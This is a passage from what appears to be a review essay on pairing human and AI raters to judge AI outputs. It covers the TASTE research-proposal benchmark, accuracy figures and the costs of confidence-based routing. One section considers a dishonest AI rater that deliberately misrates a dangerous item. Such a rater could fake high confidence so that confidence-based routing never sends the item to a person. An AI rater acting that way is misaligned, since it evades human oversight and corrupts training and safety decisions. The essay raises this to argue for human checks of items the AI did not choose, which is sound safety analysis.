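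A broader review supports the less optimistic view. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of many experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Jain and colleagues see this as a reason to combine assistance with routing, which can pick out items on which people still do better even if the AI is better overall.

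That average may not apply to checking today's AI outputs. According to Shi and colleagues, most research on combining human and AI judgments has used weak models and simple prediction tasks, such as classifying images or predicting reoffending. Stronger models make it harder for people to add anything, but long and unfamiliar outputs may give people and models more chances to make different mistakes.

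### Judging research proposals

People still clearly outperform AI raters on some tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

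The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected by chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The 77% figure is an estimate partly because the same outside researcher had not always scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

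The design favours people. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and without these filters, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

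The gap may also be narrower for some comparisons, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. *TASTE* is good evidence that a developer who wants experienced researchers' opinions can't yet get them from a model. It doesn't test whether the researchers would judge better with an AI assistant, or whether sending some comparisons to them and others to a model would help.

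### Should people stay where the AI rates better?

Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even where AI raters are more accurate, partly because some questions are about what people want. People are right by definition about their own preferences, and an AI system can't be relied on to work those out without asking them, because values change and new situations arise.

This is a strong argument for asking the people an AI system affects, but a weaker one for paying strangers to judge for them. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, evaluators had to pick the chatbot reply that the original user had preferred. On the 412 test pairs, the majority of three unaided people matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time, and Sonnet did so 53.4% of the time. Neither is far from the 50% expected from guessing. The evaluators had not seen the earlier conversation, which might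 have helped them, but they had no special access to another person's preferences.

Distrust of AI raters is a separate reason to keep an assisted human. An AI rater may have weaknesses that the system it judges learns to exploit, or it may deliberately sabotage the ratings. Jain and colleagues point out that people can do this too, but that society has far more experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because an AI rater that was right on every ordinary item and deliberately misrated one dangerous one would still beat people on almost any benchmark.

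Confidence-based routing offers little protection against a dishonest AI rater, because the AI's own confidence determines which items people see. The rater could appear confident by giving the same false verdict every time, and the item would never reach a person. If people are involved because the AI isn't trusted, they need to see items that the AI did not choose.

The case for removing people rests on accuracy and cost. Using unaided people's answers on every question would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points compared with Sonnet's answers and by 19.0 points compared with GPT-5-mini's. If those human judgments became training data, the additional errors could cause further harm.

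Routing avoids most of that loss, but it still takes time. In the DeepMind study, unaided people made about 25 judgments an hour, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 judgments. At that pace, the 280 routed sentences would take about 61 hours and produce a net gain of 30 correct labels, or about two hours of work per label gained. That may be worthwhile for a small safety test, where a few wrong labels could change a decision. It would be hard to justify for millions of training examples, especially if the money could pay for a better AI rater instead.

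Even if AI raters take over all the routine judgments, as Jain and colleagues suggest, people may still train and test those raters and write the principles the raters apply. They could also check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts, which would address some of the distrust.

Such checks are difficult when the people are less accurate than the AI. If the DeepMind rater judged 100 sentences confidently, about 8 of its verdicts would be wrong. The majority answer of unaided people was right on about 82% of such sentences. If that accuracy were the same whether the AI was right or wrong, the people would catch about 6 of the 8 errors and wrongly dispute about 17 correct verdicts. Someone more reliable would have to settle each disagreement, and roughly three in four would be human mistakes. The DeepMind researchers could use trained fact-checkers to do this, but they warn that reference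 labels will be harder to obtain as AI raters approach the level of experts.
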